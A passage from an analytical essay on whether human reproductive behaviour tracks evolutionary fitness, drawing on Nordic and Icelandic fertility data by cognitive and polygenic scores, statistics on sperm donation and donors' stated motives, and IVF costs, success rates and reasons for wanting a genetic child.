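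More educated women tend to have fewer children, as in rural Poland. In Estonia, women with only primary schooling had 0.5 to 0.75 more children than women with higher education throughout the twentieth century, according to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background*. Among men in Western countries, the number of children usually either rises with education or is highest at a middling level of education.

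Kolk and Barclay's own results are much better evidence about men than the earlier surveys. Sweden required all young men to take an intelligence test before military service, usually at 18 to 20. The two demographers linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1967 to birth registers, and could count how many children 779,146 of them had at age 45 or later. Men with the lowest scores averaged 1.41 children, while every group above the median averaged between 1.87 and 1.89. Another 2% of men showed up but did not take the test, probably because of disabilities, and averaged only one child.

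Kolk and Barclay also compared brothers, which removes the influence of anything the brothers shared, such as their parents' income. The figures below also adjust for the men's education.

| Score on the IQ scale | Children, compared with a brother who had a median score |
|---|---|
| Below 76 | −0.56 |
| 81–89 | −0.12 |
| 111–119 | +0.06 |
| Above 126 | +0.09 |

The result for Norway is similar. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Among the 572,029 men who had scores and could be followed to age 50, the average man scored 4.982 on the military's nine-point scale, and the average child's father scored 5.045. This selection differential equals about half an IQ point. It showed no long-term trend, even though family sizes fell and contraception, abortion and women's employment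 all became more common.

In both countries, the positive link comes mostly from childlessness among the lowest-scoring men. In Sweden about 20% of all men had no children, and the lowest-scoring group was roughly twice as likely to be childless as the median group. Men with low scores were also more likely to have five or more children, but too few did to affect the averages much.

This is weak evidence that intelligence leads people to pursue reproductive fitness. If it did, the difference should be largest at the top of the scale, where people are best at planning. Yet Swedish men with scores above 126 had only 0.09 more children than their brothers with average scores. The Nordic data do show that men with very low scores often have no children. Kolk and Barclay suggest that the reason could be poor health, low income or trouble finding a partner, although some of these men may want fewer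 children.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the negative results for men may come from counting children too early. The lowest-scoring Swedish fathers had their first child at 27.6 on average, and the highest-scoring at 31. Before age 30, men with low scores had up to twice as many children as men with the highest scores. A researcher who stopped counting at 30 would therefore have found a negative link between score and number of children, even though the link was positive in the final count for the same men.

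Many earlier studies also relied on surveys or on secondary school pupils, and so missed people with the lowest scores. Leaving the lowest-scoring men out of the Swedish data would remove much of the positive link.

Sex probably matters more than either of these problems. The negative link is strongest for women, whom neither study could include because the Nordic armies tested very few of them. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) reports that among 25,794 women in Iceland, each extra year of education went with 0.045 fewer children, or about 0.45 fewer for ten extra years. Among 19,903 Icelandic men, there was almost no link between education and number of children.

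Sweden and Norway may also be unusual in how generously they support parents. But the link Bratsberg and Rogeberg found was stable while that support expanded, so the support probably isn't the whole explanation.

### What a polygenic score measures

Researchers can also ask whether people with genes linked to education have fewer children. No single gene has much effect on schooling. In Iceland, the most influential variant accounts for only 0.1% of the differences between people. Geneticists therefore add up a very large number of small effects in a polygenic score:

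score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and b₁ is its weight, which depends on how much more or less schooling its carriers had in earlier studies. With three variants weighted 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.04 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.03. Kong and colleagues used about 620,000 variants, with weights estimated from data on 278,948 people in other studies.

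Their score accounts for 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' education. A person who scores one standard deviation above average could therefore expect roughly eight months more schooling than average. The score is good enough to detect a pattern among 100,000 people but nearly useless for predicting how long any one of them will stay in school.

The score is also not a measure of intelligence, since Icelanders one standard deviation higher on it scored only 3.8 points higher on IQ tests. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

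The score also doesn't isolate what genes do inside the body. Parents shape their children's home life as well as passing on genes, so a variant can get a positive weight because parents who carry it read more to their children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) warn in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* that such effects can inflate how much the scores seem to predict. The weights also depend on time and place, because a variant that helps a girl do well in exams cannot affect her schooling in a country that keeps girls out of school.

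### Slow selection against schooling

Jonathan Beauchamp made the first such estimate for the United States in 2016, using Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Both men and women with higher scores for education had fewer children. Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) puts the implied change at one to six weeks less schooling per generation. Average schooling rose by 6.2 years from 1876 to 1951. Even at six weeks per generation, selection would have removed about 18 weeks over that period.

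Kong and colleagues had a much larger sample, 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The last row below is the selection differential, which is the second row divided by the first.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of children | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| Change in children per standard deviation of score | −0.084 | −0.054 |
| Change in age at first child per standard deviation | +0.59 years | +0.44 years |
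| Selection differential, in standard deviations | −0.030 | −0.020 |

Children get half their genes from each parent, so the expected change is the average of the last row, or −0.025 standard deviations per generation. People with high scores also have their children later, which slows the spread of their genes in a growing population. With this delay included, the average score falls by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The scores of Icelanders born since 1940 fell at a similar rate, 0.012 per decade.

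The Icelandic estimate amounts to a loss of about a week of schooling per generation, close to the bottom of Beauchamp's range. The true genetic change could be larger because the score misses most of the genes involved. If all the relevant genes account for 30% of the variation in education, and the missing ones affect family size in the same way, the loss would be about eight weeks per generation. On the same assumptions, Kong and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.3 IQ points per decade. In other data, measured IQ rose by about three points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the estimated genetic decline.

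Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared 33 polygenic scores with the number of children born to 348,595 people in Britain who were past the usual childbearing age. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health generally went with fewer children. Volunteers for the study were not typical of the population, and adjusting for this made the effects 48% larger on average, but they were still small.

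*Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) found selection against scores linked to more education in all three generations it covered. Its main sample of 8,827 white Americans (PsyPost, *Human evolution in the USA*) came from the same long-running survey as Beauchamp's, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

Icelandic men with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children, while Swedish men with higher intelligence test scores had more. Both findings can be true because the polygenic score correlates only weakly with intelligence (about 0.25), and many of the Icelanders were born decades before the Swedes.

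### Schooling, early births and careers

Longer schooling explains part of the link between the scores and family size. Among the Icelandic women for whom Kong and colleagues had education records, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.097 fewer children on average. Among women with the same education, the difference was 0.071, about a quarter smaller. In Britain, education also accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect. Both studies measured education crudely, so its real share may be larger.

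The timing of births explains much more. When Kong and colleagues counted the Icelanders' children without those born to mothers aged 21 or younger and to fathers aged 22 or younger, the link between score and number of children disappeared. Women with high scores had fewer children than other women both before 22 and between 22 and 30. After 30, they made up only for the shortfall between 22 and 30.

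Some of those early births were probably unplanned. If women with higher scores were better at avoiding unplanned pregnancies, or had more reason to, they would have fewer children even if everyone wanted the same number. This is a guess, because none of the genetic studies recorded whether a birth was planned. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested a related idea, that people with certain genes take more risks and so have more children. Adjusting for attitude to risk changed the effects by only about 2%, but they measured that attitude with a single yes-or-no question, which is a poor guide to how carefully someone uses contraception.

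The cost of interrupting a career could also matter, as in Becker's theory of why high earners might have fewer children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui extend the theory to education. A young woman who expects to gain a lot from studying gives up more by having a baby at 20, so she has more reason to wait. Their model predicts that the link between genes and family size should be strongest among people who are poor, less educated, single or young when they become parents. The British data fit all of these predictions, but in the American data from 2024 the link was stronger only among poor and unmarried parents.

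Whatever the mechanism, women who postponed having children could still have had more later. A woman who has her first child at 28 instead of 21 usually has time for four or five. A fitness maximiser might delay having children to get a better job, but she would then use it to support a larger family. The Icelandic women with high scores only partly caught up.

### Does intelligence reduce the wish for children?

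None of these studies measured what people wanted, so they don't show that intelligent women want fewer children. Selection depends only on who has more children, whatever the reason. Genes linked to schooling become rarer just as quickly whether their carriers dislike babies or want three children but start too late.

One group can want fewer children than another and still have more. Suppose that men with low test scores want 2.5 children on average but have 1.4, because many never find a partner, while men with high scores want 2.0 and have 1.9. More intelligent men would then want fewer children but have more. Women with high scores might want as many children as other women but have fewer, because they find it harder to combine children with work.

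Comparing brothers rules out some other explanations. In Sweden, one extra point on the nine-point intelligence scale was associated with 0.036 more children in the whole population but 0.074 more among brothers, so differences between families had hidden about half of the link. Brothers can still differ in health, personality and luck, and any of these could affect both a test score at 18 and the chance of becoming a father.

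Bratsberg and Rogeberg argue that a convincing test of causation would need something like a reform that changed only education or only cognitive ability. For example, if a reform kept some pupils in school for an extra year, researchers could compare them with pupils who just missed it. To learn whether the extra year changed how many children people wanted, researchers would also have to ask them.

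## Why do so few men become sperm donors?

Most explanations for small families involve the work of raising children, which takes time, costs money and interrupts careers. A sperm donor can have genetic children without doing this work. He gives sperm to a clinic or sperm bank, which freezes it and uses it to treat single women, female couples, and couples in which the man has too little usable sperm. This is why the small number of donors is often called the clearest example of people passing up a chance to have more descendants.

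### What a British donor can gain

In *Donating your sperm*, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, explains the terms of donation. A man who donates through a licensed clinic is not the child's legal parent and does not have to support it. Clinics can use his sperm to create up to ten families in the UK, with no limit on the number of children in each. A donor normally visits the clinic once a week for three to six months and gets up to £45 a visit for his expenses. British law forbids paying donors more than their reasonable expenses.

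This comes to between 13 and 26 visits and a total of about £585 to £1,170. If each visit takes two hours including travel, he spends 26 to 52 hours on it.

The number of children a donor has this way varies a great deal. The National Health Service's *Sperm donation and the law* says that people who need donor sperm rarely have more than two or three children, and some have only one. A donor who reaches the limit of ten families might therefore have 10 to 20 children. A table in the HFEA's 2014 release *Information regarding donors whose sperm has resulted in five or more births* lists 504 men with ten or more children through insemination alone. They had at least 6,200 children between them, or about 12 each.

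Most donors have fewer children. According to HuffPost's *500 UK Sperm Donors Have 6,200 Children Between Them*, clinics at the time typically used one donor's sperm to treat only six women and never used sperm from nearly 20% of registered donors.

The HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the current average. About 21,400 babies were born in 2024 from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and 13% of these came from the patient's own eggs and donor sperm. Another 760 came from donor insemination, which doesn't involve IVF. About 800 new donors registered that year, and the number had been similar for several years. If births and new donors both stayed at these levels, the average donor would have

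(0.13 × 21,400 + 760) / 800 ≈ 4.4 children

in the UK. Many donors also have children in other countries, so their total is higher.

For comparison, *Sperm donor fathers 17 families and breaks UK limits* quotes an older official figure of 1.9 children for the average British family. The last column below uses the earlier rule that a person with n surviving children passes on an average of n/2 copies of a given gene.

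| | Children | Expected copies of one gene |
|---|---|---|
| Average family | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Average donor | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Donor with ten families of one child | 10 | 5 |
| Donor with ten families of two children | 20 | 10 |

The average donor therefore has more than twice as many children through donation as an ordinary father has, in addition to any he raises himself. Each of these children takes him 6 to 12 hours of effort. Few other decisions could increase a man's reproductive success as much as donating sperm.

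### A few hundred men a year

Very few British men take up this offer. The HFEA reports that the number of new sperm donors rose from about 650 in 2014 to 800 in 2024, but the share whose sperm was imported rose from 33% to 57%. Only 300 to 400 new donors a year are British. Britain has roughly 400,000 men of each age, so fewer than one man in a thousand ever becomes a donor.

Many more men say they might donate sperm than do. In an Ipsos poll of 2,233 British adults for the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility charity, 53% of men said they would consider donating and only 20% said they never would, according to the charity's news service, BioNews. Britain has about 12 million men aged 18 to 45, so if the poll is right, more than six million of them would consider donating, while about 350 a year become donors.

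The yes answers in the poll mostly reflect how easy it is to say yes to an interviewer. But they do suggest that disgust or moral objections aren't what stops most men from donating.

### Why men say they haven't donated

In 2017, Whyte, Chan and colleagues asked people in Australia to explain in their own words why they had never donated gametes (sperm or eggs). The table shows how *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes* (2022) classified the answers of 346 men. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer could fit more than one theme.

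| Theme | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Might donate under some condition | 61.8% |
| Had never considered it | 34.1% |
| Named a barrier, such as a vasectomy, religion or social norms | 23.7% |
| Refused outright | 15.0% |

The sample was young and recruited through Facebook, so the exact percentages may not hold for other men. The tone of the answers is more informative. A 33-year-old man wrote, "Nobody asked me". A 19-year-old said he would happily be a donor but added, "I don't have much motivation to go out of my way to do it".

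A man who has never thought about donating sperm hasn't knowingly declined to do it. Others may know that sperm banks exist but not whether they qualify. *Attitudes towards sperm donation in Scotland* (2025) surveyed 169 men aged 18 to 45 and found that 70.7% didn't know the criteria for becoming a donor. By the standard for a clear failure, these men's inaction is weaker evidence about their goals than a considered refusal would be.

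It is still evidence, because people look for ways to get what they badly want. Someone desperate for money finds out what jobs are available. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would eventually ask how to have them without raising them, and he could find the answer online in a few minutes. Sperm banks are too recent for selection to have given men a specific desire to visit them, but a man with a general desire for descendants wouldn't need one.

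Men also set conditions on donating. About 23% wanted more control, for example over who would receive the sperm or what would become of the children. Another 8% gave answers that Whyte and colleagues classed as "kin selection and inclusive fitness". These men disliked the idea of strangers having or raising their genetic children, though they might donate to a relative or close friend.

The label is misleading. A fitness maximiser would welcome strangers raising his child well at their own expense. These people evidently care about genetic parenthood, but this makes them want fewer genetic children. They seem to feel responsible for any child of theirs, which usually increases a parent's reproductive success but here reduces it.

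### How many men could become donors?

Most men who apply to sperm banks never become donors, and this is the weakest point in the case. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) followed every man who applied to Cryos, a large international sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States during 2018 and 2019. Only 444 of the 11,712 applicants, or 3.8%, ended up with sperm that the bank could release for use. All of the paper's authors work for Cryos or advise it.

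More applicants dropped out than failed, so this doesn't mean that 96% of men are unsuitable. The table shows what happened at each stage.

| Stage | Men who reached it | Rejected | Withdrew, didn't reply or didn't attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 11,712 | 1,372 | 4,230 |
| Semen test | 5,996 | 1,312 | 25 |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 1,782 | 2,042 |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 82 | 12 |
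| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 135 | 2 |
| Donating and final tests | 604 | 40 | 120 |
| Sperm released for use | 444 | | |

Another 114 men were put on a waiting list after applying. In all, the bank rejected 40% of applicants, while 55% dropped out.

We can use the table to estimate how many would have passed if nobody had dropped out. At the semen test, for example, 4,659 men passed and 1,312 failed, a pass rate of 78%. Multiplying the pass rates for all six stages gives

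0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14

or about one man in seven. This assumes that the men who dropped out would have done as well as those who stayed. They may have been less healthy, in which case the true figure is lower. Standards also differ between sperm banks. Pacey and colleagues cite a clinic in north-east England that accepted 3.6% of candidates and rejected most of the others for poor semen, and one in China that accepted 23%.

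Even a one-in-seven chance of becoming a donor is worth having. Donors average 4.4 children, so a man who applied and was determined to see it through could expect about 0.6 extra children. At the 3.8% acceptance rate for all Cryos applicants, he could expect 0.17. Most unsuitable men find out early, after filling in some forms and perhaps giving a sample. These estimates are rough because they combine Danish and American acceptance rates with British births. But 0.6 is nearly a third of the number of children in an average family, and few men make the small effort needed to find out whether they qualify.

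Of the 4,659 men who had passed the semen test, 2,042 (44%) dropped out when the bank sent them a medical questionnaire. This happened mainly in the United States; in Denmark, 95% of dropouts left before the semen test. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some Americans may have applied only to get a free semen test, while others may have been unwilling to disclose their medical history. Nobody asked the men why they dropped out. Some may have realised from the questions that they would fail, but a man determined to have descendants would at least have returned the questionnaire.

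Screening does rule out many men. A man who has a serious inherited disease in his family, or whose sperm does not survive freezing, may be unable to donate at a licensed clinic. He could look for recipients online instead, but in Britain he might then be the child's legal father and have to support it, which removes much of the advantage of donating.

### Could all men gain?

Demand for donor sperm is small. Treatment with donor sperm at British clinics produced about 3,540 babies in 2024, only about 0.5% of all births. If 80,000 new donors registered each year instead of 800, each would have 0.04 children on average, and hardly any would find it worth the trouble. Men in general therefore could not double their reproductive success by donating.

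One man's decision is different, because he takes the number of other donors as given. The BBC's *Sperm donor cash rises by £10 as UK faces shortage* reports that the regulator acknowledges a shortage of donors. The shortage isn't extreme. The HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) describes a patient survey in which about two-thirds of those who had used donated sperm, eggs or embryos found them easy to get, and about a quarter found it difficult. But an extra donor would gain even without a shortage, as long as some recipients chose him. He would have those children even if the recipients would otherwise have chosen another man.

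Too few local men will donate sperm for £45 a visit, so patients pay for imported sperm, at about £950 a vial according to BioNews. If most men were fitness maximisers, they would volunteer until a donor's expected number of children was too small to justify the effort. Men would compete for places, and clinics could charge them to donate. Limited demand therefore explains why only a few men can gain by donating, but not why so few try.

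### Money, anonymity and the Danish exception

Donating may also have drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Since April 2005, British donors have not been able to stay anonymous. Most people conceived from donations after that date can learn the donor's name, date of birth and last known address when they turn 18. In the Scottish survey, 61.7% of men were uncomfortable with this rule.

The rule against anonymous donation has affected the number of donors less than one might expect. Even in the early 1990s, when donors could be anonymous, clinics registered only about 400 new sperm donors a year. The HFEA reports that they have registered about 400 British donors a year since 2012, although better recruitment could have offset some of the rule's effect.

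Danish men can choose whether to be identifiable, and Cryos pays accepted donors about €65 to €70 per sample, plus extra if they agree to be identified. Far more men apply there. The 5,878 Danish applications over two years come to about 2,900 a year, and Denmark has somewhat under 40,000 men of each age. If each applicant were a different Danish man, 7% to 8% of Danish men would apply to this one sperm bank at some point in their lives. Some may have applied twice or come from abroad, so the true share is lower, but it is probably still much higher than in Britain. About 190 applicants a year became donors, or roughly one Danish man in 200.

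Denmark shows that indifference to donating isn't fixed. Pay, anonymity and a well-known sperm bank could each contribute to the difference, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributes. None of these should matter much to a man whose main aim was to have descendants. To him, a few pounds more per visit would be trivial compared with four or more children, and contact with an adult child 18 years later wouldn't reduce the number of children he had.

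Many donors worry that children conceived with their sperm will contact them. For *Danish sperm donors and the ethics of donation and selection*, Wheatley (2017) interviewed 13 men who donated in 2012 and 2013. Several feared that children would one day turn up at the door and expect something of them, or disrupt the families they already had. These men wanted the donation to affect their own lives as little as possible.

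### What donors say they want

*Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (Thirup, Skytte and colleagues, 2025) reports that research usually finds donors are motivated by a mixture of money, the wish to help people who can't have children, and curiosity about their own sperm. The mixture depends partly on the country. Some of Wheatley's Danish donors said they did it purely for money, and a few avoided alcohol or waited longer between visits because the bank paid more for better samples. One decided to donate after going through infertility treatment himself, and regarded the payment as a bonus.

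British donors have little to gain financially. The HFEA notes that donors in England live in areas at least as affluent as those of the general population, and takes this as a sign that they donate mainly out of altruism. In a survey reported by Fox News, most men who offered sperm through websites also gave altruistic reasons. Such answers are hard to check, and men may give them because "I wanted to help" sounds better than "I wanted the money" or "I wanted lots of children".

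Thirup and colleagues found more interest in genes than this earlier research suggests. They interviewed 19 Danish men whom Cryos had turned down. Most mentioned helping others, but a primary motive for nine of them was to pass on their genes. Some of these nine had nearly given up hope of having their own children because of their age or the lack of a partner. Another had a partner but did not want to be a parent, and thought it would be fun to see what came of his genes.

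This is the best evidence that some men see a sperm bank as a way to spread their genes, but it is limited. Thirup and colleagues invited 188 rejected applicants to take part, and those who cared most about being rejected may have been the most willing to talk. These men had also already applied, so even if half of all applicants felt as they did, that would be a small share of men.

They also wanted something rather different from fitness. Several liked the thought that someone was related to them and might get in touch one day. One or two such children could satisfy that wish, much as two children satisfy most parents. A red-haired man in his twenties felt a duty to pass on his red-hair genes because they were becoming rarer, but other redheads' children would have preserved the trait as well. He was also the only one of the 19 who was relieved when the bank rejected him, because the process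 had made him feel like "a bunch of data".

### Men with a hundred children

A few donors have had a great many children. In the HFEA's 2014 table, 15 men had 20 or more through insemination. One British donor's sperm went to 17 families, seven above the limit. At the average of 1.9 children per family, he would have had about 32. The European Sperm Bank, which supplies clinics in many countries, allows each donor up to 75 families worldwide and estimates that its donors help 25 families on average, according to NDTV.

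Men who ignore the limits can father many more children. In 2023 a Dutch court barred Jonathan Meijer from donating to any more prospective parents, after he had fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, announced in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children from donations he began making some 15 years earlier. Meijer's 550 children are nearly 300 times as many as the average British family has, and more than almost any ruler with a harem fathered.

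These men show that an ordinary man can have hundreds of children if he tries, even without a king's power or a billionaire's money. (Durov is a billionaire, but a donor doesn't need to be one.) Their motives are less clear. Meijer said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children. Durov wrote that a friend first asked him for help, and that a clinic's director then told him good donors were scarce and he had a civic duty to donate more. Either man could have other motives. But even if both mainly wanted to spread their genes, men like them are rare enough to make news around the world.

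Legal limits don't explain why so few men become sperm donors. Britain's limit of ten families and Germany's of 15 allow a donor far more children than most fathers have, and the Donor Conception Network points out that the United States has no legally enforced national limit. Each limit also applies only within its own country, so one man's sperm can create families in several countries. Some European governments have called for a single limit across all countries. If it were set at ten families, the European Sperm Bank would need at least two and a half times as many donors to help the same number of people.

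## Why do people go to such expense to have genetically related children?

Few men donate sperm, although it takes an hour or two a week and can give them genetic children whom strangers raise. Yet millions of people, most of them using IVF, go through injections, egg collections and repeated disappointment to have one genetic child they can raise themselves. The HFEA counted about 53,000 IVF patients in the UK in 2024, almost three times as many as in the early 1990s, and IVF babies made up 3.2% of all births. In 81% of IVF births, the egg came from the patient and the sperm from her partner.

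The expense people go to for genetically related children is the best evidence that they care about having genetic descendants, and some writers take it as a sign that human goals still match what natural selection favors. But successful IVF usually gives a couple a pregnancy, a child to raise, and a genetic link to that child. The most informative patients are those who can't have all three and must choose.

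### What a cycle of IVF involves

NHS's *IVF* describes a full cycle in six steps, which usually take three to six weeks:

1. The woman takes a drug every day for two or three weeks to stop her ovaries from producing eggs naturally.
2. She then injects herself every day for about two weeks with a medicine that makes her ovaries produce more eggs than usual, while the clinic checks her progress.
3. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle through the vagina. This takes about 20 minutes, and most women have a sedative.
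4. Her partner provides sperm, or the clinic uses a donor's.
5. The laboratory fertilises the eggs, and the clinic calls the next day to say how many embryos there are.
6. A few days later, a doctor places an embryo in the womb through a thin tube. The clinic can freeze any others for later attempts.

The woman takes a pregnancy test about 16 days after the transfer.

If a man has very few usable sperm, the laboratory can inject a single one into each egg, a technique called ICSI. Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020) say in *'Genes versus children'* that ICSI has reduced the need for donor sperm. European clinics reported 388,345 ICSI cycles and 158,649 ordinary IVF cycles in 2023 (ESHRE, *More than 1.15 million fertility treatment cycles reported across Europe*). However, clinics also use ICSI when the man's sperm is normal.

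### How many attempts a baby takes

Most IVF cycles fail. The Australian epidemiologist Georgina Chambers, quoted in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025), puts the chance of a live birth per cycle at about 30% for a woman of 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. If each cycle has the same chance p of a live birth, a woman's chance of at least one birth in three cycles is 1 − (1 − p)³, and the average number of cycles needed for a birth is 1/p.

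| Woman's age | Chance per cycle | Chance within three cycles | Average cycles per birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30% | 66% | 3.3 |
| 40 | 15% | 39% | 6.7 |
| 42 | 10% | 27% | 10 |

The figures in the last two columns are optimistic, because women get older between cycles and those whose first cycle fails tend to have worse odds to begin with.

In 2021 figures from SART, the American society of IVF clinics, 68.5% of patients under 35 had a live birth, compared with 42.6% of those aged 38 to 40 and 7.1% of those over 42.

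Many people have more than one cycle of fertility treatment. In 2022, 251,542 American patients had 435,426 cycles, an average of 1.7 each, according to the CDC. About 42% of these cycles were only for freezing eggs or embryos for later use.

Some women continue fertility treatment despite very poor odds. Remembryo's *Cumulative live birth rates in women aged 43+* describes 24,650 American women over 42 who had 54,132 cycles with their own eggs, about 2.2 each. SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025) gives women of this age a 4.1% chance of a live birth per planned egg collection. At that rate, about nine in ten of these women would have ended treatment without a baby.

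### What a baby costs

Almost three-quarters of British patients pay for their own treatment, according to HFEA's *Number of IVF patients triples in 30 years, says fertility regulator*. Most need several cycles, so they may spend more than the price of one.

Stephanie Kuku, who works for a fertility company, and her colleagues estimated the full cost of one live birth through fertility treatment in 22 countries and regions. PR Newswire's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026) reports the results as a share of a typical household's yearly income after tax. Before subsidies, a birth costs 66% of that income in Israel and 833% in most of Africa. Subsidies reduce the household's share to 13% in Israel, but only to 825% in most of Africa.

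In South Korea and Spain, where assisted reproduction is relatively affordable, it accounts for 11.8% and 11.7% of births. In Brazil, India and South-East Asia, where each birth from treatment costs around two or three years' income, the share is between 0.2% and 0.4%. People in countries with cheaper treatment also tend to have children later and so need treatment more often, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to price. But the low figures clearly aren't evidence that Brazilians or Indians care less about having children of their own.

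The next table shows the scale of treatment. The American figures come from ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), the Japanese figures from *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan*, and those for Australia and New Zealand from UNSW's *Annual registry reports*. The world estimate comes from ESHRE's *ART Fact Sheet* (2025).

| Place | Year | Cycles | Babies | Cycles per baby |
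|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (36 countries) | 2023 | 1,156,316 | 247,021 | 4.7 |
| Japan | 2023 | 561,664 | 85,048 | 6.6 |
| United States | 2024 | 449,772 | 100,158 | 4.5 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2024 | about 113,000 | about 20,900 | 5.4 |
| World | yearly estimate | about 4 million | about 1 million | 4 |

A million IVF babies is less than 1% of the world's births. This share mostly reflects how many people need treatment and can get it, since couples who conceive easily have no reason to pay for IVF.

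### Why people want a genetic child

People could want a genetically related child for at least five reasons. They may hope for a child who looks like them, or one who belongs equally to both partners. A woman may want to be pregnant. Couples may want relatives and the law to recognise them as the real parents. Finally, people may want to continue their genes, which is the only one of these reasons that is close to a wish for evolutionary fitness.

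Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples who had just had their first consultation at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. Replies came from 104 women and 91 men. Nearly all preferred a genetically related child, but they differed in how they felt about having a child who wasn't.

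| Answer | Women, about their own genes | Men, about their own genes | Women, about their partner's genes | Men, about their partner's genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I only want a genetic child | 30% | 42% | 36% | 51% |
| I don't think I would want any other child | 32% | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| I would consider another child if necessary | 36% | 26% | 30% | 22% |
| I don't care | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

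Both men and women cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own. This is very hard to explain if they were trying to spread their genes, because a man passes on as many genes with a donor's egg as with his wife's. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much their partner cares, or want to keep their partner committed to the family. The second motive could serve a person's genes indirectly, but it can't explain why anyone would put their partner's genes ahead of their own.

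The researchers also asked participants to rate the importance of 30 possible reasons for wanting a genetic child, then grouped the reasons and scored each group from 0 to 10. On this scale, 3.3 corresponds to "slightly important" and 6.7 to "important".

- Experiencing a natural process scored highest, at 6.1. This group includes conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the couple's union.
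- Avoiding legal doubt or interference from another genetic parent scored 4.4.
- Procreating one's genes scored 3.5. Because this group includes seeing oneself in the child as well as continuing a bloodline, the score doesn't separate resemblance from genetic continuity.
- Avoiding social stigma scored 1.0.

Pregnancy came up in a separate set of questions about why people wanted children at all, where it was grouped with other new experiences. Among respondents who thought they needed a genetic child to have at least some of these experiences, the group of experiences scored 4.5 for women and 3.6 for men.

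People may underreport motives that sound vain or conformist, so the low score for stigma could be misleading. The low score for genes is also compatible with an evolved preference for genetically related children, because people can have that preference without thinking about genes.

The preference depends partly on what people expect a non-genetic child to be like. About half of the respondents thought they would need a genetic child to fully experience a child's love or the special parent-child bond. Kirkman-Brown and Martins review evidence that families with donor-conceived children are as well adjusted as others, and that parents' worries about the missing biological tie fade after the birth. Learning this could weaken the preference for a genetic child in someone who wants a loving family, but it would make no difference to a fitness maximiser.

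### Own eggs or a donor's?

Older women often have to choose between trying for a genetic child and using a donor's egg, which is much more likely to work. Kirkman-Brown and Martins put a 40-year-old woman's typical chance of success at 23% with her own eggs and 55% with a donor's. A woman who wanted only to raise a child would choose the donor's egg, but a fitness maximiser never would, because the child would inherit none of her genes and she could do more to spread them by spending the money on her sister's children.

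Suppose a woman values a genetic child v times as much as a donor-conceived one. If she can try only one option, her own eggs are the better choice when

0.23v > 0.55

or when v is above about 2.4. Over the age of 42, with a 4.1% chance from her own eggs and roughly 50% from a donor's, v would have to be above 12. The women who had cycle after cycle at that age seem to have cared a great deal about having a genetic child.

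They may have cared less about having a genetically related child than these ratios imply. Fertility patients tend to overestimate their chances, according to Kirkman-Brown and Martins, and a woman who believes her own eggs give her a 30% chance needs a much weaker preference for a related child to try them. She can also use a donor's eggs later if her own fail, so trying her own first takes time and money and causes distress, but it doesn't necessarily prevent her from becoming a mother.

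Many women eventually accept donor eggs. AJMC's *Predicting Live Birth Rates for Women Using Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes American data in which 96,916 women had embryos from their own eggs transferred and 25,831 had embryos from donor eggs. Some women may appear in both groups, but the donor-egg group is more than a quarter the size of the other.

Kirkman-Brown and Martins argue that patients put too much weight on their own genes, because people's genes are nearly all alike. This may be good advice for someone who wants a family, but it is irrelevant to fitness, because selection acts on the variants that differ between people. An unrelated donor's child is no more likely to carry the patient's variants than any other stranger's child.

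### Donors, adoption and stopping

Donor conception separates some of the reasons for wanting a genetic child. The last column shows the share of British IVF births in 2024.

| Source of egg and sperm | Woman's genes | Male partner's genes | Pregnancy | Share of births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and partner | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |
| Patient and sperm donor | Yes | No | Yes | 13% |
| Egg donor and partner | No | Yes | Yes | 5% |
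| Both donated | No | No | Yes | 1% |

The 13% of babies born from patients' own eggs and donor sperm are poor evidence that men are willing to raise another man's genetic child. About 6,500 of the 53,000 patients were single women or women with female partners, who need donor sperm however much they value genetic relatedness. If they had babies at the same rate as other patients, they had about 2,600, nearly as many as the roughly 2,800 born this way. The 5% born from donor eggs and a partner's sperm are clearer evidence that people are willing to raise someone else's genetic child, because most of these women probably tried, or at least considered, using their own eggs first.

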